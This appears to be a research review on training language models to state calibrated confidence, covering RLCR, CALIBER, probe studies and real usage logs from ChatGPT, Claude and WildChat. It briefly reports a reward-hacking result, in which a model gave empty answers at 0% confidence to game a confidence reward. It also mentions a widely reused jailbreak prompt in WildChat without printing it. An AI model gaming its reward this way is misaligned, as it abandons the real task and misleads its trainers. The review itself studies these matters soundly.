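Damani and colleagues trained separate versions of Qwen2.5-7B on two datasets. The first has 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs needed to answer from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had to answer without enough evidence. The second dataset has 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers from the Big-Math collection.

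The experiments compared RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning, which bases rewards only on whether answers are right or wrong. They also included a classifier, a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained to judge the answers of the model that had ordinary reinforcement learning. One version was trained with the log score and another with the Brier score. The table shows the results of training on HotpotQA.

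| Test set | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, ordinary | ECE, log classifier | ECE, Brier classifier | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| TriviaQA | 62.2% | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| SimpleQA | 12.4% | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| CommonsenseQA | 90.8% | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 39.5% | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
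| MATH-500 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.20 |

RLCR has the lowest average ECE on the six new datasets, at 0.21. The log classifier averages 0.24, the Brier classifier 0.33 and the ordinarily trained model 0.46. The order varies between datasets. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the ordinarily trained model has the lowest ECE because it expresses near-certainty and is almost always right.

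The RLCR model is mostly underconfident on CommonsenseQA and mostly overconfident on SimpleQA. It gets 91% of CommonsenseQA answers right, so overconfidence can account for at most 9 of the 30 points of calibration error. On SimpleQA it gets 12% right, so underconfidence can account for at most 12 of the 34 points. The model's confidence doesn't fall enough on very hard questions or rise enough on very easy ones.

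The RLCR model answered 44.4% of held-out questions from its modified HotpotQA set correctly. If it had stated 44.4% confidence for every answer on the six new datasets, its average ECE would have been about 0.24, only slightly worse than its actual 0.21. Its average Brier score would have been 0.26, compared with an actual 0.21, so its varying confidence did carry some information about whether its answers were correct.

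The AUROC is better evidence of transfer. RLCR averaged 0.68 on the six new datasets, compared with 0.50 for ordinary training and 0.58 and 0.60 for the two classifiers. Neither classifier beat RLCR on any of the six. The classifiers were nearly as good as RLCR on HotpotQA, the training dataset, so tests on that dataset alone would not have shown their weakness on new ones.

Training on mathematics gave similar results, but with less transfer.

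| Test set | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, ordinary | ECE, log classifier | ECE, Brier classifier | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of three sets) | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| TriviaQA | 58.3% | 61.0% | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| SimpleQA | 15.2% | 12.0% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| CommonsenseQA | 89.3% | 90.1% | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
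| GPQA | 50.0% | 43.3% | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| HotpotQA | 49.7% | 48.3% | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

RLCR's average AUROC on the five new datasets is only 0.60. On SimpleQA it is 0.52, barely above chance.

Damani and colleagues also checked whether the written analysis explains the gains. When they told the HotpotQA-trained RLCR model to skip the analysis, its average ECE on new datasets rose from 0.21 to 0.26. Adding an analysis to the ordinary model lowered its ECE only from 0.46 to 0.39, so most of the improvement comes from the reward. The researchers acknowledge that RLCR's calibration error on new subjects is often still high in absolute terms, and they expect a more diverse training set to help.

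### CALIBER: confidence before and after reasoning

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a reasoning model to state its confidence both before it starts a problem and after it has an answer, with a different target for each. Before it starts, the model can estimate only how likely it is to solve the problem, whereas afterwards it can judge the particular answer it reached.

During training, the model attempts each problem 32 times. If 8 attempts succeed, the target for its confidence before reasoning is 25% in all 32 attempts. The target for its confidence after reasoning is 100% in the 8 successful attempts and 0% in the other 24. Both estimates receive a squared-error reward, and a correct answer earns a separate bonus.

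Training with all the rewards from the start failed because the first estimates soon collapsed to a few values. The target for the first estimate is the same in every attempt at a problem, so its reward varied little and the other rewards outweighed it. Finlay and colleagues therefore trained the first estimate alone for 400 of 500 steps with a 7B model and 100 of 500 with a 30B model.

Both models come from Cohere and were trained only on Big-Math problems with numerical answers. The table gives the ECE of the confidence after reasoning, and includes results for ordinary reinforcement learning and for Finlay and colleagues' own version of RLCR.

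| Model and test set | Accuracy, CALIBER | ECE, ordinary | ECE, RLCR | ECE, CALIBER | AUROC, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 78.0% | 0.211 | 0.092 | 0.028 | 0.806 |
| 7B, GPQA | 38.2% | 0.609 | 0.149 | 0.093 | 0.585 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 63.0% | 0.317 | 0.161 | 0.082 | 0.809 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 5.0% | 0.789 | 0.546 | 0.296 | 0.669 |
| 30B, mathematics | 81.7% | 0.162 | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.797 |
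| 30B, GPQA | 58.0% | 0.400 | 0.130 | 0.025 | 0.731 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 57.0% | 0.418 | 0.144 | 0.111 | 0.857 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 4.9% | 0.942 | 0.437 | 0.399 | 0.673 |

CALIBER's results on new datasets are much better than a constant confidence could achieve. If the 30B model had always given its accuracy on mathematics as its confidence, its ECE would have been about 0.24 on GPQA, 0.25 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on SimpleQA.

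Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets to test whether they matter. The swapped 7B version was as well calibrated as CALIBER on mathematics, with an ECE of 0.024. But its ECE on SimpleQA was 0.529, compared with 0.296 for CALIBER, and it was also worse calibrated on GPQA and TriviaQA. Comparing the two versions on mathematics alone would not have shown that CALIBER transfers better.

Finlay and colleagues suggest that estimating success in advance teaches a model to recognise difficult subjects from the question. The 7B model's confidence before reasoning fits this explanation, since it averaged about 75% on mathematics and 38% on SimpleQA. The 30B model's confidence does not fit, because before reasoning it averaged 93% on mathematics and 88% on SimpleQA, where the model got 5% of questions right. Its confidence on SimpleQA fell to about 45% only after reasoning. If the advance estimate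 helps the larger model, it must do so in some other way.

### Rewarding confidence alone

A developer can also leave a model's answers as they are and reward only its confidence. Damani and colleagues tried this, giving an already trained model the Brier reward without the bonus for correctness. When the reward applied to the whole response, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers at 0% confidence. When it applied only to the analysis and the confidence, the model kept its accuracy, but its calibration was worse than with RLCR on both HotpotQA and new datasets.

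*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the same approach to keep the model from gaining reward by answering badly. Llama 3 8B first answers a question, then the training treats that answer as fixed and applies a log-score reward to the confidence alone. After training on TriviaQA, the model had an ECE of 0.023 and an AUROC of 0.859 on that dataset, with unchanged accuracy.

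As with RLCR, the trivia training improved the ranking of answers on two new multiple-choice datasets but did not reliably improve the level of confidence. On MedQA, the AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66 and the ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On CommonsenseQA, the AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64, but the ECE stayed at about 0.29. Stating 100% for every answer would have given almost the same ECE on CommonsenseQA, 0.284. Always stating 63%, the model's accuracy on TriviaQA, would have given an ECE of 0.085 there and matched the trained model's ECE on MedQA.

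A probe trained on the same TriviaQA questions was slightly better calibrated than the rewarded model on TriviaQA, with an ECE of 0.019. It was worse calibrated than the rewarded model on the new datasets, with an ECE of 0.482 on CommonsenseQA and 0.210 on MedQA. RLCR's comparison with separate classifiers showed the same pattern. These results suggest that the confidence a model learns to state transfers better than estimates from a separate component, though neither group isolated the cause.

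Bani-Harouni and colleagues also tested whether training on single answers carries over to lists, using QAMPARI, a dataset of questions with several correct answers each. Without confidence training, the model had an ECE of 0.532 on these lists. Training on single answers reduced it to 0.178, and training on lists reduced it to 0.106. Training on single answers therefore gave most of the improvement that training on lists gave, though the list items are still short facts that a program can check one by one.

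Supervised training, in which a model learns directly from the correct answers, can also improve calibration. Yaldiz and colleagues compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning, with 500 training examples per task. They trained Qwen3 models on CommonsenseQA and tested them on OpenBookQA, another multiple-choice dataset. They also trained models to label prompts as safe or unsafe and tested them on XSTest, a different set of prompts.

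On OpenBookQA, the ECE was 0.04–0.05 after supervised training and 0.05–0.12 after reinforcement learning, depending on the model's size. On XSTest, the ranges were 0.07–0.12 and 0.12–0.20. But the supervised models answered without reasoning and were about three points less accurate on average, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of reasoning. A modified form of reinforcement learning, which pushes the model towards equal probabilities for all options after a wrong answer, kept the higher accuracy. Its ECE was 0.02–0.05 on OpenBookQA and 0.06–0.15 on XSTest. Both datasets differ only slightly from the training dataset, since they pose the same kind of task.

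### From mathematics to factual recall

Calibration learned on mathematics carried over to TriviaQA, even though a model can often find a mistake in its mathematical working by checking the steps and has no steps to check when it tries to remember a name. The ECE of CALIBER's 7B model on TriviaQA fell from 0.276 to 0.082 while its accuracy stayed at 63%, so the improvement came from its stated confidence. The 30B model also became much better at giving its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones, with its AUROC rising from 0.60 to 0.86.

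SimpleQA also tests factual recall, but its questions are far more obscure. Finlay and colleagues say it needs separate interpretation because every method gets only about 5% right, which leaves few correct answers for estimating calibration and discrimination. This is a reason for caution about the AUROC, but it matters less for the ECE, because 5% of 4,326 questions is more than 200 correct answers, about as many as there are questions in the whole GPQA test. The overconfidence on SimpleQA is far too large to be a sampling error.

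On SimpleQA, CALIBER's 7B model stated an average confidence of 34% in its wrong answers and 47% in its right ones. The 30B model stated 44% and 53%. Overall, average confidence was about seven times accuracy for the 7B model and nine times for the 30B model. Their Brier scores were 0.163 and 0.214, worse than the 0.05 they would have received by always stating 0%. Ordinary reinforcement learning left both models close to certain of their answers. CALIBER's training removed most of that extreme overconfidence, but the percentages would still badly mislead anyone who relied on them.

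The choice of training questions seems to affect how well calibration carries over. On SimpleQA, Damani and colleagues' RLCR model had an ECE of 0.54 after training on mathematics and 0.34 after training on HotpotQA. HotpotQA is closer in subject to SimpleQA, and two thirds of its training questions lacked evidence that the model needed, so the model had more practice at giving low confidence when it lacked a fact. When asked who won an oceanography award in 2018, this model gave a wrong name at 25% confidence, with a note that the name was not well known in the field, while the ordinary model gave a different wrong name at 100%.

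However, a low ECE on SimpleQA doesn't prove that a method recognises obscure questions, because a method that usually gives low confidence can also get one when the model is nearly always wrong. The Brier classifier trained on HotpotQA had an ECE of only 0.06 on SimpleQA but 0.63 on GSM8K, where 80% of the answers were right, so its confidence was evidently far too low on easy mathematics.

These experiments cover large changes in subject and difficulty, and some changes in form. Models trained on HotpotQA had paragraphs to read in training but not on TriviaQA, and models trained on mathematics went from giving numerical answers to giving names and multiple-choice letters. Changes in form can cause errors even when a model finds the right answer. One version of RLCR trained on mathematics often solved a question in another subject, then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding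 a warning to the prompt raised its average accuracy on new datasets from 43.8% to 49.8%.

All the test questions still have short, checkable answers, and none comes from a user. Real requests may be as easy as CommonsenseQA, where RLCR was underconfident, or as obscure as SimpleQA, where it was overconfident. Its average error on a mixture would therefore depend heavily on the proportions.

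## What confidence training teaches a model

The training sets in these experiments are too small to teach a model much about any subject, yet calibration often improved on subjects they barely covered. The model must therefore have learned something at least partly general, and there are three plausible accounts of what that is.

Confidence training could teach a model different things. It could teach the model to express as a number a signal of uncertainty it already has, in which case calibration should transfer wherever that signal exists. It could teach the model which topics it tends to get wrong, which should help only with similar topics. Or it could teach the model only how confident to be on average for the training set, in which case its calibration should fail when its accuracy changes.

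Suppose a model gets 80% of sports questions and 40% of opera questions right, and trains on equal numbers of both. Its users then ask about tax, where it gets 50% right.

| What the model learned | Confidence on sports | Confidence on opera | Confidence on tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| To report its own uncertainty | Varies by question, 80% on average | Varies by question, 40% on average | Varies by question, 50% on average |
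| Which topics go wrong | 80% every time | 40% every time | Whatever it states for the most similar topic |
| The typical level | 60% every time | 60% every time | 60% every time |

A model that has only learned how accurate it is on each topic can easily seem to know which of its answers are right. On the training mixture, a model that states 80% confidence for every sports question and 40% for every opera question is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.71, but it can't tell a right answer about sports from a wrong one. Tests within a single topic are more informative, and tests that compare two answers to the same question are better still.

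### A signal left over from pretraining

The self-report account works only if the model has a signal to report. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why one should exist in a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) of ordinary text.

To measure a model's confidence, researchers have it answer a question 50 times. A program or another language model then groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. The model's confidence is the share of answers in the largest group. The model is calibrated over meanings if this share matches how often the largest group is right.

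Next-token training doesn't group answers by meaning, but it does use the log score, a proper scoring rule. Suppose that whenever the largest group of answers with the same meaning holds 70% of the probability, it is right only 60% of the time. The model could then improve by moving a little probability from every wording in that group to the other answers. Going from 70% to 60% would reduce its average log loss by about 0.023 per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss. They assume that pretraining makes any improvement that is easy to learn.

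How easy this improvement is depends on the question. The model writes one token at a time, so to make a "Paris" answer less likely, it has to adjust the probabilities for its first word, before the phrasing is determined. It therefore needs an early estimate of how likely its answer is to be "Paris", but not of whether Paris is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model with such estimates throughout its answer could make the adjustment with a small extra computation, but they don't prove that training would teach the model to do this.

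The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer in a phrase or a sentence. It doesn't predict this for chain of thought, where the model writes out its reasoning first and often can't anticipate the answer. It also doesn't cover instruction-tuned models (those trained further to act as assistants) if that training used a reward or preferences instead of the log score.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models from four families, using two mathematics datasets, TriviaQA and SimpleQA.

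| Model | Short answer or one sentence | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Nearly always well calibrated | Underconfident on mathematics |
| Instruction-tuned | Often overconfident | Underconfident on school mathematics, overconfident on harder problems |

Base models with fewer than a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as much larger ones. The underconfidence with chain of thought occurs because the most common answer is nearly always right but often has only a modest majority.

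A comparison of three related versions of Mistral 7B supports the explanation. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example answers, both trained with the log score, were better calibrated than a third version trained further on preferences between pairs of answers. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned base models to predict which answers they would give to a mathematics question from the question alone. The models that could learn this were also better calibrated.

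So a base model has a usable confidence signal, at least for short answers. But Nakkiran and colleagues measure it by sampling, and leave open whether a model's stated confidence is calibrated in the same way. They also expect exceptions such as TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit common misconceptions and don't resemble typical pretraining text.

The same signal may also correspond to different chances of being correct on different kinds of questions. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, agreement between repeated answers differed in this way between trivia and mathematics. When this happens, a model's stated confidence can match the signal exactly and still be too high.

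### How a model arrives at the number it states

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) looked inside Google's Gemma 3 27B to find where its stated confidence comes from. They showed the model a trivia question and its own answer, then asked for a confidence category. The model processes text from left to right, so its internal state at the line break after the answer can't depend on the request for confidence that follows.

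That state still influences the rating. When the researchers pushed it in a direction typical of high or low confidence, the stated confidence rose or fell accordingly, but the same push one token later had no effect. When they replaced the state with one from a different question on which the model had low confidence, the rating dropped, even though the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. The model apparently evaluates an answer as it finishes writing it and retrieves the result if asked for a rating.

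The evaluation draws on more than the probabilities of the answer's words. Those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the state at the line break explained 38%. Despite the extra information, stated confidence predicted correctness less well than the average word probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

Kumaran and colleagues found a similar mechanism on mathematics and exam questions, and in two other models. If confidence training adjusts this mechanism, its effect should carry over to subjects outside the training set. This is a conjecture, because Kumaran and colleagues didn't study models before and after such training.

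Miao and Ungar (2026) report in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* that models have information about their accuracy that they don't use when stating confidence. They trained one probe to predict how often Qwen2.5 7B would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts, and its predictions correlated at 0.80 with the actual rate. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state. The two probes' directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04.

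The angle is weaker evidence than it seems, because two probes with nearly perpendicular weights can still make correlated predictions when activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A practical test by Miao and Ungar is more convincing. They built a system that reads the model's accuracy signal and adjusts its stated confidence to match, and they report that calibration improved by a factor of four to seven. According to the self-report account, confidence training makes the same connection between the accuracy signal and stated confidence.

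Their experiments also suggest how training could change only a model's overall level of confidence. They could move Llama 3.1 8B's mean confidence on MMLU from 19% down to 4% or up to 76%, using an internal direction derived only from mathematics problems. Qwen2.5's mean confidence moved much less, between 58% and 69%. If one internal direction controls confidence on every subject, training on a hard dataset could lower confidence everywhere, including on questions the model answers well.

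### Judging an answer or recognising a hard question

Kapoor and colleagues tested whether their models had learned more than which topics are difficult. They kept the right-or-wrong labels in the training set but replaced the models' answers with incorrect answer options. A model trained on this altered set can learn which questions tend to be answered wrongly, but it can't learn what distinguishes a right answer from a wrong one.

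The altered training worked moderately well, matching a probe on the unmodified model but doing significantly worse than training on the original answers. Topic and difficulty therefore account for part of what the model learns, and the rest must come from the relation between question and answer. The test may understate how much topic contributes, because the model sees only wrong answers in training and then has to judge real ones.

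Kapoor and colleagues found that Mistral 7B achieved a higher AUROC when judging Llama 2 7B's answers than Llama did when judging its own. This is evidence against the model relying on private information about its own state, which should give it an advantage on its own answers. A classifier using general-purpose numerical summaries of the text, with no access to either model's internal state, also did about as well as a probe.

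In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with larger models. Qwen2.5 72B was better than Llama 3 70B at predicting whether Llama's answers to MMLU questions were right. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the answers. When they hid Llama's answers and asked only whether Llama would succeed, Qwen was right 78.2% of the time and Llama 77.6%. They treat this near-tie as evidence against self-knowledge, but the evidence is weak because Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have worked about as well.

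They then trained a single judge, based on Qwen3-8B, on graded answers from eight models. The table compares its AUROC on MMLU with that of judges trained on only one model's answers.

| Model that gave the answers | Among the eight? | Judge trained on that model | Judge trained on eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 0.857 | 0.890 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Yes | 0.811 | 0.865 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 0.835 | 0.867 |
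| Phi-3-mini | No | 0.853 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-32B | No | 0.876 | 0.877 |

The joint judge did at least as well in every case, including on two models that were not part of its training. It was trained on about eight times as many graded answers as each of the others, which may explain some of its lead.

Xiao and colleagues also varied the information they gave the judges. Accuracy improved when they added the chosen option to the question, and again when they added the full wording of the response. Adding the option raised accuracy by seven points for the joint judge and four for the single-model judges, which suggests that the joint judge was better at using its own knowledge of the subject. The wording helps because "I believe the answer is 4" and a bare "4" may not be equally reliable. It may be less useful when users ask for a different style of answer.

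Much of the training therefore seems to teach a model to check an answer against what it knows about the world. This skill should transfer to any subject the model knows well but work poorly on obscure facts, because a model that doesn't know the right answer will often fail to recognise a wrong one. Reward-trained models are severely overconfident on SimpleQA, which fits this prediction.

Some experiments also point to self-knowledge. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked a model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation where it had no answer to check, asked whether it knew the answer. The training gave one point for a correct answer and another for correctly saying whether it knew the answer.

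Before training, Qwen2.5 3B indicated that it could answer about 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong, according to rates calculated from the published results. After training on TriviaQA, the figures were 71% and 31%. Park and colleagues report that the improvement carried over to other datasets and languages. They also taught the model invented facts before the trivia training, and afterwards it was better at identifying which of these facts it had learned. Memorizing which trivia topics it did well on could hardly have helped it with invented facts.

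*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) makes the strictest comparison, using models that pass text through the same layers several times. Early in the reasoning, the models' internal states only slightly improved predictions, based on question difficulty, of which questions they would get right. But those states still helped to distinguish successful from unsuccessful attempts at the same question, which topic and difficulty can't do.

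### Why probes often fail to transfer

If a model had the same internal signal of correctness for every task, a probe that found it on one dataset should work on the others. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) tested probes on four models and ten datasets. The probes worked best on the tokens that contained the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. Reading those tokens instead of the last token raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 for one version of Mistral 7B on TriviaQA.

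Even these probes carried over only between tasks that require similar skills, such as recalling facts. On other tasks, they were no better than measures based on word probabilities. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models represent correctness in several ways, each specific to a skill. This resembles the topic account, with skills in place of topics.

Later results partly support this. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), probes transferred well between school mathematics and olympiad problems, which differ greatly in difficulty but need related skills. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes on one collection of texts and tested them on another. They had an AUROC of 0.84–0.94 on question answering but only 0.64–0.70 on summaries, although the training collection also contained summaries. So a probe can transfer poorly to a new dataset even when the task has the same name.

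A probe may also fail because it learned the wrong direction from an unusual dataset. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes trained only on TruthfulQA had an AUROC of 0.39–0.66 on three other datasets, even though probes trained on those datasets found a signal. Distrusting popular beliefs helps on TruthfulQA but not on most exam questions. The paper recommends training on several datasets together, so that the probe has to find a direction that works for all of them.

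A detector's input also affects how well it transfers. The detector in *TriLens* (2026) measures how uncertain the model is about the next token at each layer. On datasets it hadn't trained on, its mean AUROC was 0.848, compared with 0.738 and 0.678 for two other detectors. TriviaQA was the worst of the four training sets for transfer, but the mean was still 0.826. A detector that uses only measures of uncertainty has less chance to learn a dataset's peculiarities, which supports the self-report account.

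Some models seem to have a more general signal than others. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) moved probes between three datasets and measured their lead over a baseline that always predicts the more common outcome. Probes for a Llama model kept 81% of their lead, while those for Gemma and Qwen models did worse than the baseline on average.

Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, may partly explain the poor transfer. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes transferred better between ordinary false statements and sycophantic ones (which tell users what they want to hear) in base models than in chat models. Nakkiran and colleagues' results also suggest that post-training can disturb a signal the base model had.

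Probes transfer even less well between models. In a small test in *CHORD* (2026), detectors trained on the activations of one 8B model performed close to chance on another. The judges that Kapoor and Xiao and their colleagues trained could assess unfamiliar models because they used the text of the answers rather than activations, whose format differs from model to model.

A failed probe shows only that one particular direction doesn't carry over, and a different method might still find a more general signal. When Kapoor and colleagues tested transfer from multiple choice to open answers, fine-tuning with LoRA transferred where a probe did not. Training that changes the model's features may make a general signal easier to read, or it may teach the model to check answers in a way that a simple probe can't.

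### What the accounts imply for choosing questions

The level account explains some failures well. Steyvers and colleagues' models became less well calibrated on TruthfulQA, where they were right much more often than on the training questions. Xiao and colleagues' joint judge is a clearer example, because its ranking transferred but its level didn't. On TriviaQA, the judge trained on MMLU had an AUROC of 0.896, compared with 0.895 for one trained on TriviaQA itself, but its ECE was 0.105, compared with 0.023. Adjusting its confidence using 5% of the TriviaQA data, or roughly 700 graded answers, reduced its ECE to 0.031.

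To get the model's overall level of confidence right, a developer needs training questions about as hard for the model as its users' questions, or a small graded sample of users' questions to adjust its confidence after training. Matching the subjects isn't enough, because training on easy tax questions would make the model overconfident on hard ones.

The idea that models base their confidence on a question's topic fits the moderate success of training on swapped answers, but it can't explain why Wang and colleagues' models, trained only on trivia, lowered their confidence on biomedical questions by roughly the right amount. To the extent that a model does rely on topics, its training set has to include the subjects users ask about.

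That result fits better with the self-report account and with the experiments in which a model learns to check answers. If either skill is what carries over, covering every subject matters less than including situations in which the model's usual clues mislead it. In the A/B example, the model that stays calibrated can tell the two types of question apart. A real model similarly has to learn when agreement among its answers indicates that they are correct and when it reflects a repeated mistake. Trivia gives it little practice at this. It gets more from mathematics problems on which it repeats an error and from wrong answers that sound convincing.

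Practice at one form of self-assessment may also fail to carry over to another. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, training a model to rate single answers didn't reliably improve its ability to compare questions, or vice versa, which suggests that training doesn't simply give a model access to one general signal.

Developers can check what their own models have learned by sampling several answers to each question in an existing dataset, grading them, and comparing the model's confidence in right and wrong answers to the same question. A model that has learned only how confident to be on each topic, or a typical confidence level, will show no difference.

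Nakkiran and colleagues' prediction test doesn't need graded answers, so developers could apply it to logged requests. If a base model can't learn to predict its own answers to some type of request, the theory gives no reason to expect its confidence to be calibrated on those requests. The researchers tried the test only on mathematics questions, and it would be harder to apply to requests whose answers don't fall into a few distinct meanings.

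## What people ask, and how models' confidence holds up there

Researchers chose the questions in all of these training experiments. We need logs of actual conversations to see how well such questions match real use. OpenAI and Anthropic both analyse their own users' conversations, and academic researchers have published conversation logs.

### The logs and whom they leave out

For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues took one message from each of about 1.1 million sampled ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. The researchers, who were OpenAI staff and academic economists, read none of the messages. Software removed personal details, and a language model then sorted each message by topic and purpose, using up to ten earlier messages as context.

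The sample covers only logged-in people with personal accounts, not business or education accounts. It also leaves out anyone who gave an age under 18, anyone who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, and all deleted conversations. People may be more likely to delete a conversation about a rash or a divorce than one about a recipe. If so, the sample has too few of the questions where misplaced confidence could do the most harm.

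OpenAI has since turned the study into a regular series, *Signals individual data*, which runs to September 2026. Like the study, it covers only personal accounts. It also excludes the coding tool Codex, so OpenAI warns that the data probably understate business and technical use.

The June edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (2026) sorts conversations with Claude by what Claude produced, such as an explanation or a report. The figures cover the chat product and Cowork, which people also use for longer tasks, but not the programming tool Claude Code or companies that connect their own software to Claude.

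Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WILDCHAT*, offered free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to share their conversations for research. Between April 2023 and May 2024 they gathered just over a million conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses. Outsiders can read and grade these conversations, but not OpenAI's or Anthropic's. However, people who accept such an offer are unlikely to be typical users. For example, one prompt for getting around the models' restrictions appears 3,903 times but comes from only 211 users.

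| Kind of request | ChatGPT, 2024–25 | Claude, 2026 | WildChat, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 21.3% | 17% (explanations) | 6.3% (factual information) |
| Writing | 28.1% | About a third (all written documents) | 61.9% |
| Advice | 28.3% (including 10.2% tutoring) | 11% (guidance) | 13.6% (analysis and explaining decisions) |
| Programming | 4.2% | About a sixth (including other technical work) | 6.7% |

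*What ChatGPT Users Want* gives the first three ChatGPT figures as averages over the study period. The WildChat figures come from a sample of 1,000 conversations and cover only the first message of each conversation in English.

The three collections' categories match only roughly. OpenAI's classifier counts "How do black holes work?" as tutoring, whereas Anthropic's would probably count the reply as an explanation. But in all three, most requests are for something other than a fact. The mix also depends on why people use the model. Explanations make up 25% of personal conversations with Claude and 9% of work conversations.

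### A mix that keeps changing

Between July 2024 and July 2025, information seeking rose from 14% to 24% of ChatGPT messages, while writing fell from 36% to 24% and technical help from 12% to about 5%. Requests involving images and other media rose from 2% to just over 7%. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), the media share has since reached 7.8%, but advice, writing and information seeking are still the three largest categories.

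By the theory's measure, these shifts are mild. The largest density ratio is about 3.5, for images and other media. So if the requests within each topic had stayed the same, the mean squared distance between a model's confidence and its true chance of being right could have grown by a factor of about 3.5 at most.

The share of conversations about a narrow subject can change much faster. Anthropic found that tax-related conversations were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A model that is overconfident about tax would therefore mislead far more people in mid-April than on an average day of the year.

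Most narrow subjects are also rare. According to an earlier Anthropic report, from January 2026, people used Claude's chat product for over 3,000 different work tasks. The ten most common made up 24% of the sampled conversations. The others each averaged about one conversation in 4,000, so a random sample of 1,000 requests would miss most of them.

### How many requests resemble a factual question

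Broadly defined, a factual question asks for information that should be the same for everyone. Chatterji and colleagues use this test to separate information seeking from advice. They count the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon as information and a training plan for a particular runner as advice. Their information category also includes shopping and recipes, which have little in common with trivia. Its "specific info" subcategory, which covers people, events and other general knowledge, is the closest match to dataset questions.

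The Independent reports that specific information was the most common single request in the study. Its share must therefore be between 10.2% of messages, the share for tutoring, and 21.3%, the share for information seeking as a whole. So about 10–21% of ChatGPT messages resemble a factual question in this broad sense. The figure for WildChat is only 6.3%, probably because its users asked for so much writing.

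These shares depend on an imperfect classifier. Chatterji and colleagues compared its topic labels with those of human judges on 149 WildChat messages. The classifier's agreement with the judges' majority view had a Cohen's kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Pairs of judges averaged 0.47 with each other. The classifier put fewer messages under information seeking and more under advice than the judges did, so the true share of factual questions may be somewhat higher.

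Far fewer requests would fit into TriviaQA, where every question has a short answer. OpenAI's instructions to the classifier give six examples of requests for specific information. One is a request for the name of a song with a certain lyric, which could be a quiz question. Another is which teams are in this month's Champions League final, which also has a short answer, but one that changes every year. The other four are about regenerative agriculture, Marie Curie, current conflicts in the Middle East, and recent breakthroughs in cancer research, and each needs at least a paragraph to answer.

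OpenAI chose these examples as illustrations, so they aren't a random sample of messages. But if about a third of requests for specific information have a short answer, quiz-like questions make up only about 3–7% of ChatGPT messages. The share is smaller if the answer also has to stay the same over time.

But people also rely on facts in many replies to requests that aren't factual questions. A reply about the causes of the French Revolution may contain a dozen factual claims, although OpenAI's classifier labels the request as tutoring. Chatterji and colleagues sorted messages by purpose and found that 49% asked for information or advice that would help the user understand something or make a decision, 40% asked ChatGPT to produce something, and 11% did neither. Stated confidence could be useful in replies to many of that 49%, well beyond the questions that look like trivia.

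### How real requests differ in form

The published conversations allow a more detailed comparison with TriviaQA. Zhao and colleagues give figures for WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of a million real conversations.

| | TriviaQA | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of a user's message | One sentence | 296 tokens | 70 tokens |
| Share in English | All | 53% | 78% |
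| Average number of exchanges | 1 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

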